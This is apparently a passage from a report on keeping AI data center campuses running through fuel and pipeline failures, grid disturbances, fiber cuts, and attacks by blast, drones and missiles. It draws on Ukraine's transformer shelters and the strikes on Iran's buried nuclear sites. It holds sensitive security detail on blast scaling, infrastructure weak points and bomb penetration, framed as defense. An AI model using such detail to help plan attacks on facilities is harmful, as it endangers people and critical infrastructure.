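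The price of the fuel matters less. At $1 a liter, diesel for a gigawatt costs $6.5 million a day, while leaving a gigawatt of equipment as expensive as Atlanta's idle costs about $20 million a day. A two-day supply of diesel could also last eight days at a quarter of full power, which is more than enough to keep the cooling on and copy the training state elsewhere.

### One pipeline

A campus that gets all its gas through one pipeline doesn't need fuel trucks, but it still depends on an outside supply. Holbrook and colleagues cite a Texas contract that implies a gigawatt of engines needs about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day. If the pipeline fails for nine hours a year, or 0.1% of the time, the campus can have power at most 99.9% of the time however many spare engines it has, which is slightly worse than the average US grid.

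Such a plant may be best used alongside a grid connection large enough for the whole campus. A severe winter storm can still cut off both supplies, because many power stations burn gas and some of the compressors that push gas through pipelines run on grid electricity. If the two supplies failed independently, both would be down 0.00007% of the time (0.1% × 0.07%), or about 22 seconds a year.

Operators can reduce this dependence with a second pipeline from a different source, engines that can also burn diesel, or a store of liquefied gas. Each day of running at a gigawatt would require about 9,400 cubic meters of liquefied gas, which is more space than the diesel would need. The contract also matters, because a pipeline company can cut off customers on cheaper "interruptible" service when gas runs short.

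Project Jupiter's reliance on one pipeline has already put the whole campus at risk of delay. In April 2026, after New Mexico regulators questioned the pollution limits in the project's permit applications, the developers replaced the planned turbines and diesel generators with fuel cells. In July, the state's top land official rejected the pipeline meant to supply them. The pipeline company has since moved its target date from August 2026 to February 2027, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May. Once the campus opens, a break in that line could stop the fuel cells, and the plan no longer includes diesel generators to replace them. The Virginia site that lost its turbines kept running on diesel generators, although neighbors complained about the fumes and noise.

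### When many sites leave the grid at once

On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. According to NERC, automatic breakers tried several times to restore the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted no more than 66 milliseconds but cut the local voltage to 25 to 40% of normal.

Many data centers had controls that counted these dips and, after three within a minute, moved the site to backup power until someone switched it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load then dropped off the grid. According to Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts in total, spread over some 60 connection points of no more than 85 megawatts each. Most of that load stayed off the grid for hours.

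A sudden drop in demand raises the grid's voltage and frequency. The rise was small in 2024, but the disturbance of July 22, 2026 was larger. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, puts the total drop in demand at about 3,800 megawatts for PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states. A preliminary timeline from Dominion, the local utility, shows a first drop of 2,970 megawatts. The resulting high voltage pushed more sites onto backup power about a minute later, which reduced demand further.

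Regulators now want large data centers to ride through brief voltage dips instead of disconnecting from the grid. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT requires sites to return to more than 90% of their earlier power use within two seconds of the voltage recovering, though it exempts many sites that were running or had signed agreements before November 14, 2025. PJM has proposed a similar two-second limit (Egan and Choi, 2026, *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*). Dominion requires its largest customers to ride through at least six restoration attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, similar to the 2024 sequence.

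National rules are following more slowly. In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write mandatory standards (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). They would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, but the first standards won't set a minimum for riding through dips. Wharton expects that minimum in 2027.

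These rules limit how quickly a site can island to protect itself. Its batteries have to carry the load through a series of dips and return it to the grid within seconds each time. Authorities can also ask sites to leave the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to run their backup generators (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). This uses fuel that a site may need in a later outage.

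### How long replacements take

A new main transformer takes 36 to 52 months to arrive, and a high-voltage breaker takes 12 to 57 months, according to Ghosh and colleagues. The wait could be longer after a solar storm that damaged many transformers at once.

One estimate of the wait for small gas turbines is 18 to 24 months, but Holbrook and colleagues say manufacturers' first open slots are now after 2030. The later date is probably the better guide for an operator who has just lost a turbine and has no order in place. Some companies sell their places in the queue, and one buyer paid 16% above the fixed price, or 46% with all costs included. Gas engines are easier to get. The developer of the Monarch campus in West Virginia ordered two gigawatts of them in January 2026, for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027.

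On-site generation can help a campus survive the loss of its main transformer. In the design that Ghosh and colleagues propose, the generators feed the buildings at 13.2 kilovolts, bypassing the high-voltage substation. The campus could keep running for the three or four years a replacement transformer might take, if the plant can carry the whole load and its permit allows it to run that long. A plant that connects at high voltage would need its own large transformers.

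Using many small generators also limits the damage from losing one. Frontier's plans include 620 engines, so each failure removes less than 0.2% of capacity. But the engines share switchgear, which could take a long time to replace after a fire.

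## Keeping a site connected: fiber routes and network backup

A campus with its own power plant still depends on outside sources for data, software and instructions. Nearly all of this arrives through fiber-optic cables that cross hundreds of miles of land the campus owner doesn't control, where an excavator operator can cut one by accident.

### What a cut-off site loses

A training run that fits inside one campus can continue without an outside connection if its data and software are already there. During the outage, however, engineers elsewhere can't monitor the run and new checkpoints can't be copied off campus, so a fire would destroy more work. The run may also fail to restart after an ordinary crash if the login system it needs is in another city. Operators can find such dependencies by disconnecting the site in a test.

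A training run spread over several campuses usually stops when the links between them fail, because its accelerators can no longer exchange results. If each campus holds a full copy of the model, one campus may be able to continue alone. Training methods that exchange data less often can tolerate longer breaks.

A service answering users fails immediately, even though all its chips still work, unless the operator has room for the requests at another campus.

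### Why two carriers may share one route

A company worried about fiber cuts often leases lines from two carriers. This protects it if one carrier has a billing dispute or a software failure, but the two lines may still run through the same duct. Carriers rent space from each other because digging is expensive, and they tend to choose the same short routes.

A shared-risk group is a set of network links that one incident can disable together. *ASCEND* (ValizadehAslani, Phatarpekar et al., 2026) gives ducts and neighboring fiber segments as examples. Links also form such a group when they share a bridge, a building entrance, an amplifier hut or a coastal station where submarine cables come ashore.

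Suppose a campus leases four lines of 400 gigabits per second from three carriers.

| Line | Carrier | Campus entrance | River crossing | First amplifier hut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | East | Road bridge | Hut 1 |
| 2 | B | East | Road bridge | Hut 2 |
| 3 | C | West | Road bridge | Hut 1 |
| 4 | C | West | Rail tunnel | Hut 3 |

A fire on the road bridge would cut lines 1, 2 and 3, and all three carriers would lose a line. Only line 4 would still work, leaving 400 of the original 1,600 gigabits per second. If the company had canceled line 4 to save money, it would still have three carriers, but the fire would disconnect the site. Lines 1 and 4 share nothing in the table, so those two alone would also leave 400 gigabits per second after any single failure. Lines 2 and 3 add capacity in normal operation but don't increase what remains after the worst single failure.

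Even a short shared stretch can matter more than the rest of the route. Where records of past cuts are missing, ValizadehAslani and colleagues suggest treating the chance of a cut as proportional to a cable's length. *Transition-Aware Routing in Hybrid Hollow-Core/Single-Mode Fiber Networks* (2026) quotes an old industry figure of 4.39 cuts a year per 1,000 miles of cable, and a repair time of 12 hours. For a 700-mile route:

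700 miles × 4.39 cuts ÷ 1,000 miles × 12 h ≈ 37 h of downtime per year

Two such routes with nothing in common would be down together for an average of nine minutes a year. If they shared ten miles of duct, the average would rise to about 41 minutes. Most of that would come from a 12-hour outage about once every 23 years, when someone cuts the shared stretch.

Public records suggest that carriers commonly share fiber routes. *InterTubes* (2015), by Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, mapped long-distance US cables and found many carriers in the same ducts. A reviewer, David Wetherall of Google, called the map "not convincing" as an assessment of the risk, partly because it left out wireless and satellite links, according to Route Fifty's *Internet map shines a light on capacity and security* (2015). *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model* (2026) also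 finds sharing in Australia, where each of six providers typically shares a given risk group with three of the other five.

Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, examined 47 large network operators worldwide. They found 153 pairs of operators at one campus, which means that 18 of the 47 had equipment there. They also compared submarine cables serving the same region. On the transatlantic corridor, 31% of cable pairs came ashore within 25 kilometers of each other, and in East Asia all of them did. A shared address or beach doesn't prove that two particular leased lines run side by side, so a buyer still has to ask the carriers whether they do.

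### Building separate routes

Redundant fiber lines need entrances on opposite sides of the campus and separate equipment rooms. Outside the campus, they need different rights of way (the strips of land where a carrier may dig) all the way to different network hubs. A useful contract gives the customer maps of the actual ducts and requires notice before the carrier moves a line, since the move can put both lines in the same trench.

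Sahoo and Acharya propose a simple check on a carrier's maps using round-trip delay, which grows by about one millisecond for every 102 kilometers of fiber. If two supposedly separate lines have almost the same delay, they may follow the same route, though separate routes can also be equally long. Sahoo and Acharya have not yet tested the method.

Companies with several campuses can connect them in a ring, so that traffic can go the other way around if a link is cut. A second cut splits the ring in two, but adding links across the middle to form a mesh reduces that risk. The remaining links also need enough spare capacity for the diverted traffic. If each pair of campuses in a three-campus ring exchanges one terabit per second, a cut sends one pair's traffic through the third campus, and the two remaining links must each carry two terabits per second. Operators keep this capacity as spare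 wavelengths, which are separate colors of light that each carry their own signal through the same strand of fiber.

Light also fades as it travels, so long routes need an amplifier hut every 80 to 100 kilometers, or about a dozen over 700 miles. Each hut needs electricity, so two routes through different counties can still fail together in a long blackout if all their huts rely on one utility and have only a few hours of battery power. Generators at the huts help, as does running the second route through another utility's territory.

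How fast the network switches to the spare path depends on its settings. The survey *Optical Networks* (2024) divides recovery methods into protection, where the operator reserves a backup path in advance, and restoration, where the network tries to find one after the failure. *ScaleAcross* (2026) describes a test of an emulated network between training sites. The network took three minutes to detect a dead link and reroute traffic with default settings, and about 110 milliseconds with a faster detection protocol. A three-minute interruption may be long enough for the training software to time out and stop the run.

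Some cuts can also be anticipated, because a fiber can pick up the vibrations of nearby digging. In a simulation with six minutes' notice of each failure, *Just-in-time Restoration with Distributed Fiber Sensing in Metropolitan Optical Networks* (2026) found that moving traffic early reduced disrupted connections by 92% compared with ordinary restoration. In practice, digging won't always be detected six minutes before a cut, and the method needs a free path to move the traffic to.

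### Cuts and repairs on land

Most damage to buried cables is accidental. In US data for 2025, telecom lines suffered more than half of all reported damage to underground utilities, and other utilities caused 70% of those incidents, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Underground Utility Damage Worsened in 2025* (2026). Deliberate damage is growing. The cable industry association NCTA counted 18,327 attacks on US communications infrastructure in 2025, 59% more than the year before. Many thieves want copper, but in Washington state, according to an FCC speech, they severed fiber while pulling out copper cables, leaving thousands of people unable to make emergency calls.

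Repairs to cables on land usually take hours. On July 24, 2025, the research network AmLight (2025) lost a 100-gigabit line between Miami and Jacksonville, and the carrier restored it 12 hours and 39 minutes later. That is close to the old 12-hour planning figure, though it is only one repair.

Larger cables take longer to repair because crews must rejoin every strand. JEC's *Understanding Fiber Network Outages and Restoration Efforts* gives 2.5 to 4 hours for a cable of 96 strands and 5 to 10 hours or more for one of 288. At that pace, one crew would need 60 to 120 hours for the 3,456-strand cable that a contractor cut at the internet provider Ziply Fiber in July 2025. The same contractor hit the network again during the repair. Ziply says no residential customer lost service, although other connections came back gradually. A repair contract for an AI campus should therefore provide for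 several crews and spare cable, and specify how soon the first truck arrives and the order in which crews rejoin the strands.

### Cuts and repairs at sea

Submarine cables matter to campuses that serve users overseas or train with sites on other continents. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), reports 150 to 200 cable faults a year worldwide, more than 80% of them caused by human activity, mainly fishing and dragged anchors. Most faults go unnoticed because operators have other routes for the traffic, according to Recorded Future's *Submarine Cables Face Increasing Threats Amid Geopolitical Tensions and Limited Repair Capacity*.

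The faults that reach the news look different. Recorded Future's research arm, Insikt Group, found 44 publicly reported cases of cable damage in 2024 and 2025. Dragged anchors caused 25% of them, and 31% had no known cause. The 44 cases fell into 32 groups, so some incidents damaged several cables.

Half of the 3,053 subsea cable repairs between 2007 and 2024 began within eight days of the fault, but a few very long delays pushed the average to 22.7 days. The yearly average delay rose from under 20 days in 2012 to more than 50 in 2024. The ITU attributes the rise mainly to permits, because the numbers of repairs and repair ships stayed about the same. In March 2024, one operator said approval to repair its Red Sea cable could take eight weeks, and the repair was not completed until July.

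Repairing a subsea cable takes one to three weeks, even without permit problems. Engineers need one to three days to locate the fault, three to five to prepare a ship and two to five to reach the site. Raising the cable can take hours or days, joining it takes one to three days, and reburying it takes one or two.

Cable owners share the cost of standby repair ships through regional agreements. One in the Atlantic has more than 60 members, and the zone around Japan, China and South Korea has kept two ships on standby. These agreements work well for scattered faults, but an earthquake in 2006 caused 13 faults within hours, more than a few ships could repair at once. According to Sofia Connect's *ITU's submarine cable resilience report puts numbers on a problem* (2026), about 70 ships worldwide can repair cables, but only 20 to 25 are dedicated to that work, and a new ship costs $100 million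 to $150 million. A campus that depends on submarine cables therefore needs enough working capacity on other routes to operate for weeks while a cable is out of service.

### Microsoft's network between AI campuses

Microsoft has built a network, which it calls the AI WAN (wide-area network), to join its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, along with older AI supercomputers. General cloud traffic doesn't use it, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes some of the fiber as new and some as older fiber the company already owned.

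Microsoft added 120,000 fiber miles in the US in a year, increasing its total by more than a quarter. A fiber mile usually means one strand running for one mile, so the figure is a poor measure of how many separate routes there are. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the two campuses are roughly 700 miles apart, so a single cable of about 170 strands between them would account for all 120,000. Microsoft calls the network highly resilient but does not give the number of routes. Having its own strands protects Microsoft from other companies' traffic, but if those strands share a duct with other companies' fiber, an excavator can cut them all at once.

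A message and its reply take at least 11 milliseconds over 700 miles of fiber, compared with a few microseconds inside a data center. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) simulated training across two sites and found that the best distance between them was 10 to 100 kilometers. Microsoft accepts a much longer distance because it couldn't find enough land and power in one place. Engineers can reduce traffic between campuses by combining results within each campus before exchanging them, as *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) describes.

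Companies seldom publish the cost of a single route, and the available totals cover whole building programs. The US carrier Lumen, for example, had signed nearly $9 billion in private fiber contracts by mid-2025, according to MarketBeat (2025). TeleGeography forecasts that more than $14 billion of new undersea cables will enter service from 2025 to 2027.

The cost of an outage is easier to estimate. The Atlanta campus's equipment costs about $13 million a day. If the campus depended on one 700-mile route and sat idle for the 37 hours a year calculated earlier, it would waste about $20 million of computing time a year. A second route would then be worth up to $20 million a year. It would be worth more if the Wisconsin campus stopped too, and less if Atlanta could switch to other work during a cut.

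### Radio and satellite links

Radio and satellite links can bypass a broken cable, but with far less capacity. A microwave link sends a narrow beam between two towers within sight of each other, and can carry traffic across a river after a bridge fire cuts the cable. Satellites can reach a campus when every nearby cable is broken. Insikt Group expects both to restore only a fraction of the bandwidth lost in a major outage.

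If a satellite terminal can send 100 megabits per second, matching AmLight's line would take 1,000 terminals. Each worker in a modern training cluster has a connection of 400 gigabits per second or more, according to *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026), so replacing one worker's connection would take at least 4,000 terminals. Satellite is therefore no use for ordinary training across campuses, and it is far too slow for copying large checkpoints.

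The link has enough capacity to run the site. If 10,000 sensors each send 100 bytes a second, they use only eight megabits per second. The remaining capacity could carry alarms, calls with repair crews, and commands to pause the run or save a checkpoint. Some users' chats would also fit, because plain text is compact, but sending those users to another campus is usually better.

The satellite terminal needs its own battery and a path to the control systems that bypasses the main network equipment. Staff also need a way to log in that doesn't depend on the fiber, or they could be locked out of the site's systems even with a working satellite link.

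## Protecting surface buildings from blast, drones and missiles

Spare generators and separate fiber routes help a site keep running after it loses equipment. Distance, walls and air defense reduce how much an attack destroys. Engineers have long protected embassies and government offices from bombs on the ground, but drones and missiles are harder to protect against because they can fly over perimeter barriers.

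### How distance weakens a blast

An explosion sends out a wave of compressed air that weakens as it spreads. Engineers predict its peak pressure from the scaled distance, Z, which is the distance from the explosion, R, divided by the cube root of the weight of explosive, W:

Z = R ÷ W^(1/3)

Explosions produce the same peak pressure at the same scaled distance, which is the distance divided by the cube root of the charge weight. Doubling the distance therefore offsets a charge eight times as large. *MIL-HDBK-1013/14*, a US military handbook, lists a pressure of 3.6 pounds per square inch at 143 feet from 500 pounds of TNT and at 285 feet from 4,000 pounds. If the wave hits a wall head-on, reflection raises the pressure on the wall to about 8 pounds per square inch, or to 31 at half the distance.

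Two explosions with the same peak pressure can do different damage, because the blast from a larger charge lasts longer. Eight times the explosive at twice the distance produces the same peak pressure, but the blast lasts about twice as long, so a wall that survived the smaller explosion may fail.

Standoff is the distance between a building and the closest point an attacker's explosives could reach. Operators create it with fences and vehicle barriers, and by receiving deliveries away from the main halls. Where land is cheap, the *MIL-HDBK-1013/14* handbook recommends increasing standoff before strengthening or moving buildings. This advice suits many AI campuses, since 67% of planned US data centers are in rural areas, according to the Modern War Institute.

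According to WBDG, a design guide for US federal buildings, strengthening a building gets much more expensive when the standoff falls below about 50 feet, while land and fencing cost more as the standoff grows. The total cost is usually lowest at a moderate standoff, and the guide's preferred minimum is 50 feet.

A drone or missile can eliminate this standoff by exploding on the roof. Under the scaling rule, a charge at a tenth of the distance needs only a thousandth of the explosive to produce the same peak pressure. The damage covers a smaller area, but that area may include a coolant main or a switchboard.

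### Walls, openings and compartments

Plain concrete shatters under a blast. Closely spaced steel bars make it ductile, meaning it can bend and absorb energy while still carrying its load. The frame also needs redundancy, so that if one column fails, the beams pass its load to other columns. Without redundancy, a local failure can spread through the building, which engineers call progressive collapse.

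The *Reference Manual to Mitigate Potential Terrorist Attacks Against Buildings*, a US Homeland Security publication, cites the Khobar Towers complex in Saudi Arabia as a success. In 1996, a truck bomb equivalent to 20,000 pounds of TNT exploded near an eight-story building there. The builders had tied its concrete panels together under a British code meant to prevent progressive collapse, and the damage stayed at the front of the building. Adding such redundancy to a finished building is difficult, and in a data hall, extra columns could also obstruct the racks.

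Doors, air intakes and cable entrances need protection too, because blast pressure that gets inside can lift floors built only to carry weight from above. Blast-rated doors have strong frames and latches to hold them shut. Valves in air ducts can close when the pressure jumps, and angled passages stop fragments from flying straight in. Earth banks, thick walls or gabions (wire cages filled with rocks or sand) can catch fragments before they reach the building.

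Fire can do more damage than the explosion that starts it. On September 11, 2001, falling debris set fire to several floors of 7 World Trade Center. The sprinklers failed to put out the fires, the firefighters lacked water, and the building collapsed about seven hours later. A data center can limit such losses with fire-resistant walls between halls, sealed cable holes and a protected water supply. Battery rooms need separate compartments because lithium battery fires are hard to put out.

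Duplicate equipment should also be far enough apart that one explosion can't destroy both sets. A 2N hall already has two groups of generators, so putting them on opposite sides of the building requires longer cables but no extra generators.

Federal blast rules aim mainly to save lives, as WBDG explains, and they limit the required strength of walls and windows to keep costs down. An AI company might want a higher standard, because a blast that injures no one in a data hall could still stop training by cracking a coolant pipe.

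### Why outdoor equipment is hard to enclose

Servers can run in a sealed concrete room if pipes carry their heat away, but the coolers at the other end of those pipes need open air. Suppose 100 megawatts of computers heat that air by 10°C as it passes through dry coolers:

100,000 kW ÷ (1.0 kJ/kg·°C × 10°C) = 10,000 kg of air per second

That is about 8,300 cubic meters a second. At three meters per second, the air would need about 2,800 square meters of intake openings, more than a third of a soccer field, and about the same area of exhaust openings. Cooling towers that evaporate water need less air, but they can't be sealed in either. Builders can put walls between groups of coolers and nets above them, as long as neither blocks too much air.

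Generators need air for their engines and an outlet for the exhaust. Transformers are easier to enclose because they turn less than 1% of the power passing through them into heat. They still need enough clearance around high-voltage parts to keep electricity from jumping to the wall, and room for a crane to remove a damaged unit.

### Ukraine's shelters for transformers

Ukraine has the best-documented large program of this kind. After Russia began mass attacks on the power grid in October 2022, the government had standard shelters designed for the most important substations. These substations can cover dozens of hectares, so the stronger shelters protect only the equipment that is hardest to replace, mainly autotransformers, which transfer power between high-voltage lines.

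The definitions in the table come from Business Censor's investigation *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025) and from the former head of the grid operator Ukrenergo, in Ukrainian News' *Ukrenergo names 3 levels of protection of energy facilities from air strikes*. Shaheds are long-range attack drones. The Level I count comes from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* (2025), and the Level I result comes from NV's *How Ukraine fortifies its energy facilities from Russian missile and drone strikes*. The energy minister gave the latest Level II count in Ukrinform's *Шмигаль каже, що за пів року був лише один випадок ураження балістикою*.

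| Level | Structure | Meant to stop | Completion | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Sandbags and gabions | Blast waves and debris from near misses | 90 facilities by 2025 | Debris damage fell by nearly 60% |
| II | Reinforced concrete around a transformer | A direct hit by a Shahed | 235 structures by November 2026 | Some survived up to 20 drone hits, but a missile penetrated at least one |
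| III | Massive permanent structure | A direct hit by a single missile | None by October 2025, with work suspended | No finished structure to test |

Ukrenergo paid an average of up to 120 million hryvnias for each Level II shelter, or about $2.9 million at 42 hryvnias to the dollar. Shelters at sites run by the state Restoration Agency cost 200 million to 500 million hryvnias per transformer. A parliamentary commission concluded that the agency's prices were three to four times market levels. The agency's 22 Level III contracts averaged about $106 million each, five times its average Level II contract. The government suspended most of that work in 2024 and said foreign partners didn't want to fund such an expensive design before anyone had tested it.

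Corruption and poor planning also delayed simpler projects. *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* (Дуніна, 2026) reports that contractors had finished none of 26 planned shelters in the Kyiv region by November 2026, although they had received more than 40% of the original budget in advance. Work began before the designs were ready, and the military's General Staff found that some of the designs didn't account for drones.

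The evidence that Level II shelters resist drones is fairly strong. By late 2025, the commission had recorded only one case of a missile penetrating a shelter and destroying its transformer, while several transformers had been lost at sites with unfinished shelters. The claim that shelters have withstood up to 20 drone hits comes from the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, in RBC-Ukraine's *Concrete sarcophagi protect transformers even after 20 Shahed hits* (2026). Officials responsible for the program supplied most of these results, which are hard to check because of wartime secrecy.

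The evidence that shelters work against ballistic missiles is weaker. Shmyhal said in November 2026 that only one had hit a protected facility in six months, but that figure means little without the number Russia aimed at such facilities. He also says engineers can now repair protected sites in a week after a ballistic strike, when repairs used to take months. Experts interviewed in *Иллюзия защиты* (Дунина, 2026) say Level II doesn't stop ballistic missiles. Both could be right if a shelter limits the damage without preventing it. Spare parts may also partly explain the faster repairs, since Ukrenergo told hromadske that it held two to three times its normal reserve of high-voltage equipment.

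Russia first concentrated on Ukrenergo's large substations, but by late 2025 it was also attacking railway substations and smaller regional ones, few of which had shelters. Ukrainian military intelligence attributed the change mainly to Russia's increased drone production, though the shelters at the large substations may have contributed.

### What a campus could copy

The results apply most directly to a campus's main transformers. If a one-gigawatt campus had ten, Level II shelters for all of them would cost about $30 million at Ukraine's lower price. The whole campus would cost about $38 billion at the Atlanta site's cost per megawatt, so the shelters would add less than 0.1%. Even at several times that price, the shelters could be worthwhile for equipment that takes three or four years to replace.

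A power plant is a better comparison for the rest of the campus. Serhii Sukhomlyn, head of the Restoration Agency, says fully enclosing a large thermal plant would take about five years and tens of billions of hryvnias, or at least hundreds of millions of dollars. He calls this unrealistic and favors protecting selected parts so that the plant can keep running at reduced output. An AI campus could likewise protect its switchboards, pumps and control rooms. Ukrenergo is already extending its shelters to substation controls.

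Data halls are much larger than transformers, and a planned campus in Utah covers 40,000 acres. Much of that land will be empty, but the halls, coolers and power plants will be spread too widely for a few concrete boxes to cover.

### Detecting and stopping drones

Radar, cameras, microphones and radio receivers can detect an approaching drone. Detection does not stop the drone, but it gives staff time to take shelter and, if the network is fast enough, to save a checkpoint.

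Jamming drowns out the radio signals that some drones use for control or navigation. It does little against drones that don't need those signals, and it can interfere with the site's own radios. Ukrenergo spent about $10 million on electronic warfare equipment in 2024, but only ten of its 22 priority sites were fully equipped by the end of that year.

Guns and small interceptor drones can shoot down slow attack drones. Ballistic missiles are far faster, and intercepting them requires missile systems such as the US-made Patriot, which only armed forces operate.

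US law generally bars private companies from jamming radio signals or damaging aircraft, including drones, so those tasks fall to authorized government agencies. Autonomy Global's *Drone Threat to Data Centers* advises operators to install sensors now and add ways to disable drones when the rules permit. It notes that physical hardening needs no such approval.

Even a good air defense can fail if many drones arrive together. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance of stopping every drone is 60% in an attack of 10 (0.95^10) but only 13% in an attack of 40. The odds may also worsen during an attack as the defenders run out of ammunition. Russia launched about 400 Shahed drones at Ukrainian energy sites during the 2022–23 heating season, and by late 2025 it could launch that many in one night.

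Cost also limits air defense. Shmyhal puts a Patriot missile at about $3 million and says stopping one ballistic missile takes two or three, which makes a Level II shelter cheaper. But the shelter isn't designed to stop a direct missile hit, and an air defense battery protects everything around it, including people. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, recommends using shelters and air defense together and says the combination has repelled some attacks.

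In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, Joe Dominguez, who runs the US power company Constellation, asks who will insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone can destroy. One small drone is unlikely to destroy a whole campus, but it could shut one down by hitting critical equipment. A gigawatt of idle equipment costs about $20 million a day, so even a $3 million interceptor missile would be worth firing if it prevented a day's outage. Comparing the interceptor's price with the drone's is therefore misleading.

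CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* points out that data centers can't move and that technology companies have no air defenses of their own. Iran's 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf made this a practical concern. Jesse Marks, an analyst quoted in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, says that oil refineries and desalination plants are just as vulnerable and that Gulf states have long defended them. He thinks the outcome depends on whether governments protect data centers the same way.

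### What surface hardening costs

*Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (Fattah, El Chmouri et al., The Washington Post, 2026) reports that security features such as perimeter walls or protection for servers could raise a data center's cost by about 5 to 7%. The estimate comes from Integrated Security Systems, which sells ballistic and blast-proof panels. It doesn't specify whether the data center's cost includes the computers, which make up most of the price of an AI campus.

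A rough calculation by Forbes gives a similar share. It assumes $12 million per megawatt for land, power and buildings, and up to $150 billion in security revenue from 250 gigawatts of data centers. That works out at 5%, excluding drone defense. This is only weak support, because Forbes presents its figure as a back-of-the-napkin estimate of the market. According to WBDG, costs differ from site to site, and it gives no standard percentage.

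PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) puts average construction costs at $10.7 million per megawatt, excluding computers. For a gigawatt campus, 5 to 7% of construction costs is $535 million to $750 million, or 1.4 to 2% of the total cost including computers at Atlanta's prices. That would easily cover Level II shelters for the main transformers and many walls and barriers. At Ukraine's contract prices, it would pay for only five to seven Level III projects, each at a single substation.

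## Underground data centers and the limits of burial

Operators can put computers in a mine, an old bunker or a new cavern, where the ground above absorbs hits that would wreck a surface building. This avoids the need to build a roof that can stop a missile, which is very expensive. The computers still need power, cooling and air from outside, and the equipment that supplies them is much harder to bury.

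### What rock, soil and concrete stop

A few meters of soil stop fragments and shield the hall below from most of an air blast. That helps against small drones and near misses. But three meters of soil weigh about five tonnes per square meter, so the hall needs a thick concrete roof just to support the soil.

How deep a penetrating bomb digs before it explodes depends heavily on what the ground is made of. In Michigan Public's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025), the NPR editor Geoff Brumfiel applied an equation from a 2005 National Academies study to the largest US bunker-busting bomb. He got up to 80 meters in silty clay but only 7.9 meters in medium-strength rock. News graphics had put the bomb's reach at about 60 meters. These are estimates, not test results, but the tenfold difference suggests that rock is much better cover than soil.

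Fractures in rock can deflect a bomb and disperse its blast, according to Raymond Jeanloz, who co-wrote the 2005 study. Reinforced concrete also resists penetration, but builders can seldom afford more than a few meters of it, so it is most useful over soil and around entrances.

A bomb that explodes before reaching an underground data hall still shakes it. Jeanloz says this ground shock weakens quickly as it travels through rock. What reaches the hall may crack coolant pipes or knock over racks even if the ceiling holds. Springs under the racks and flexible joints in the pipes reduce the damage.

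The simplest underground hall is a concrete box in a pit, covered with earth. It can be wide and easy to reach, but it has only a few meters of cover. A converted bunker already has thick walls, but its rooms are usually too small for a large cluster. A mountain cavern can have more than a hundred meters of rock overhead, but its builders have to leave thick pillars of rock between the halls and dig long tunnels for cables and pipes.

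### Iran's buried nuclear sites

Much of the public evidence on deep burial comes from Iran, which enriched uranium in underground halls at Natanz and Fordow and stored it in tunnels near Isfahan. Israel and the United States attacked these sites in June 2025.

*Update on Developments in Iran* (2025), by the UN's nuclear watchdog, the IAEA, reports that Israel's June 13 attack on Natanz destroyed power equipment on the surface, including a substation, the main power supply building, the emergency power supply and the backup generators. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the sudden loss of power had probably wrecked the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, without a direct hit on their underground hall (BBC's *Centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site likely destroyed, nuclear watchdog says* (2025)). The IAEA later found signs in satellite images that the underground halls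 had been hit directly, so the power failure may not explain all the damage.

Fordow is deeper. Michigan Public puts it beneath nearly 90 meters of rock, while Energy Connects' *Key Iran Nuclear Enrichment Site of Natanz Shows No Sign of Breach* cites Grossi's estimate of half a kilometer. By Brumfiel's calculation, a single bomb could not reach either depth through solid rock. Copp and Baldor (2025) report in *Pentagon lays out details about military tactics used in U.S. strikes* that US bombers dropped 12 penetrating bombs there on June 22. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said the bombers aimed at the ventilation shafts, which Iran had covered with concrete slabs a few days earlier.

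US agencies disagreed about the damage. An early, low-confidence assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency found significant damage but thought the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months. The CIA and others said the sites were severely damaged. The day after the attack, Grossi said nobody could yet fully assess the damage underground, but he expected it to be very significant because centrifuges are so sensitive to vibration (*IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). Later that week he said the centrifuges were no longer operational. In July, the Pentagon office that designed the bombs couldn't say whether they had reached the needed depth, according to *Pentagon Office That Designed Bombs for Iran Strikes* (2025).

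These assessments conflict less than they seem to. Shock or a power failure can ruin centrifuges in a hall that is still standing, and a country can lose a plant without losing its whole program.

Caine told senators that the US hadn't used its penetrating bombs at Isfahan because the site was probably too deep, CNN's Bertrand and Cohen reported. The attack there appears to have hit the tunnel entrances instead. According to the Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites*, retrieving and disposing of the uranium will take weeks or months of work with special machinery.

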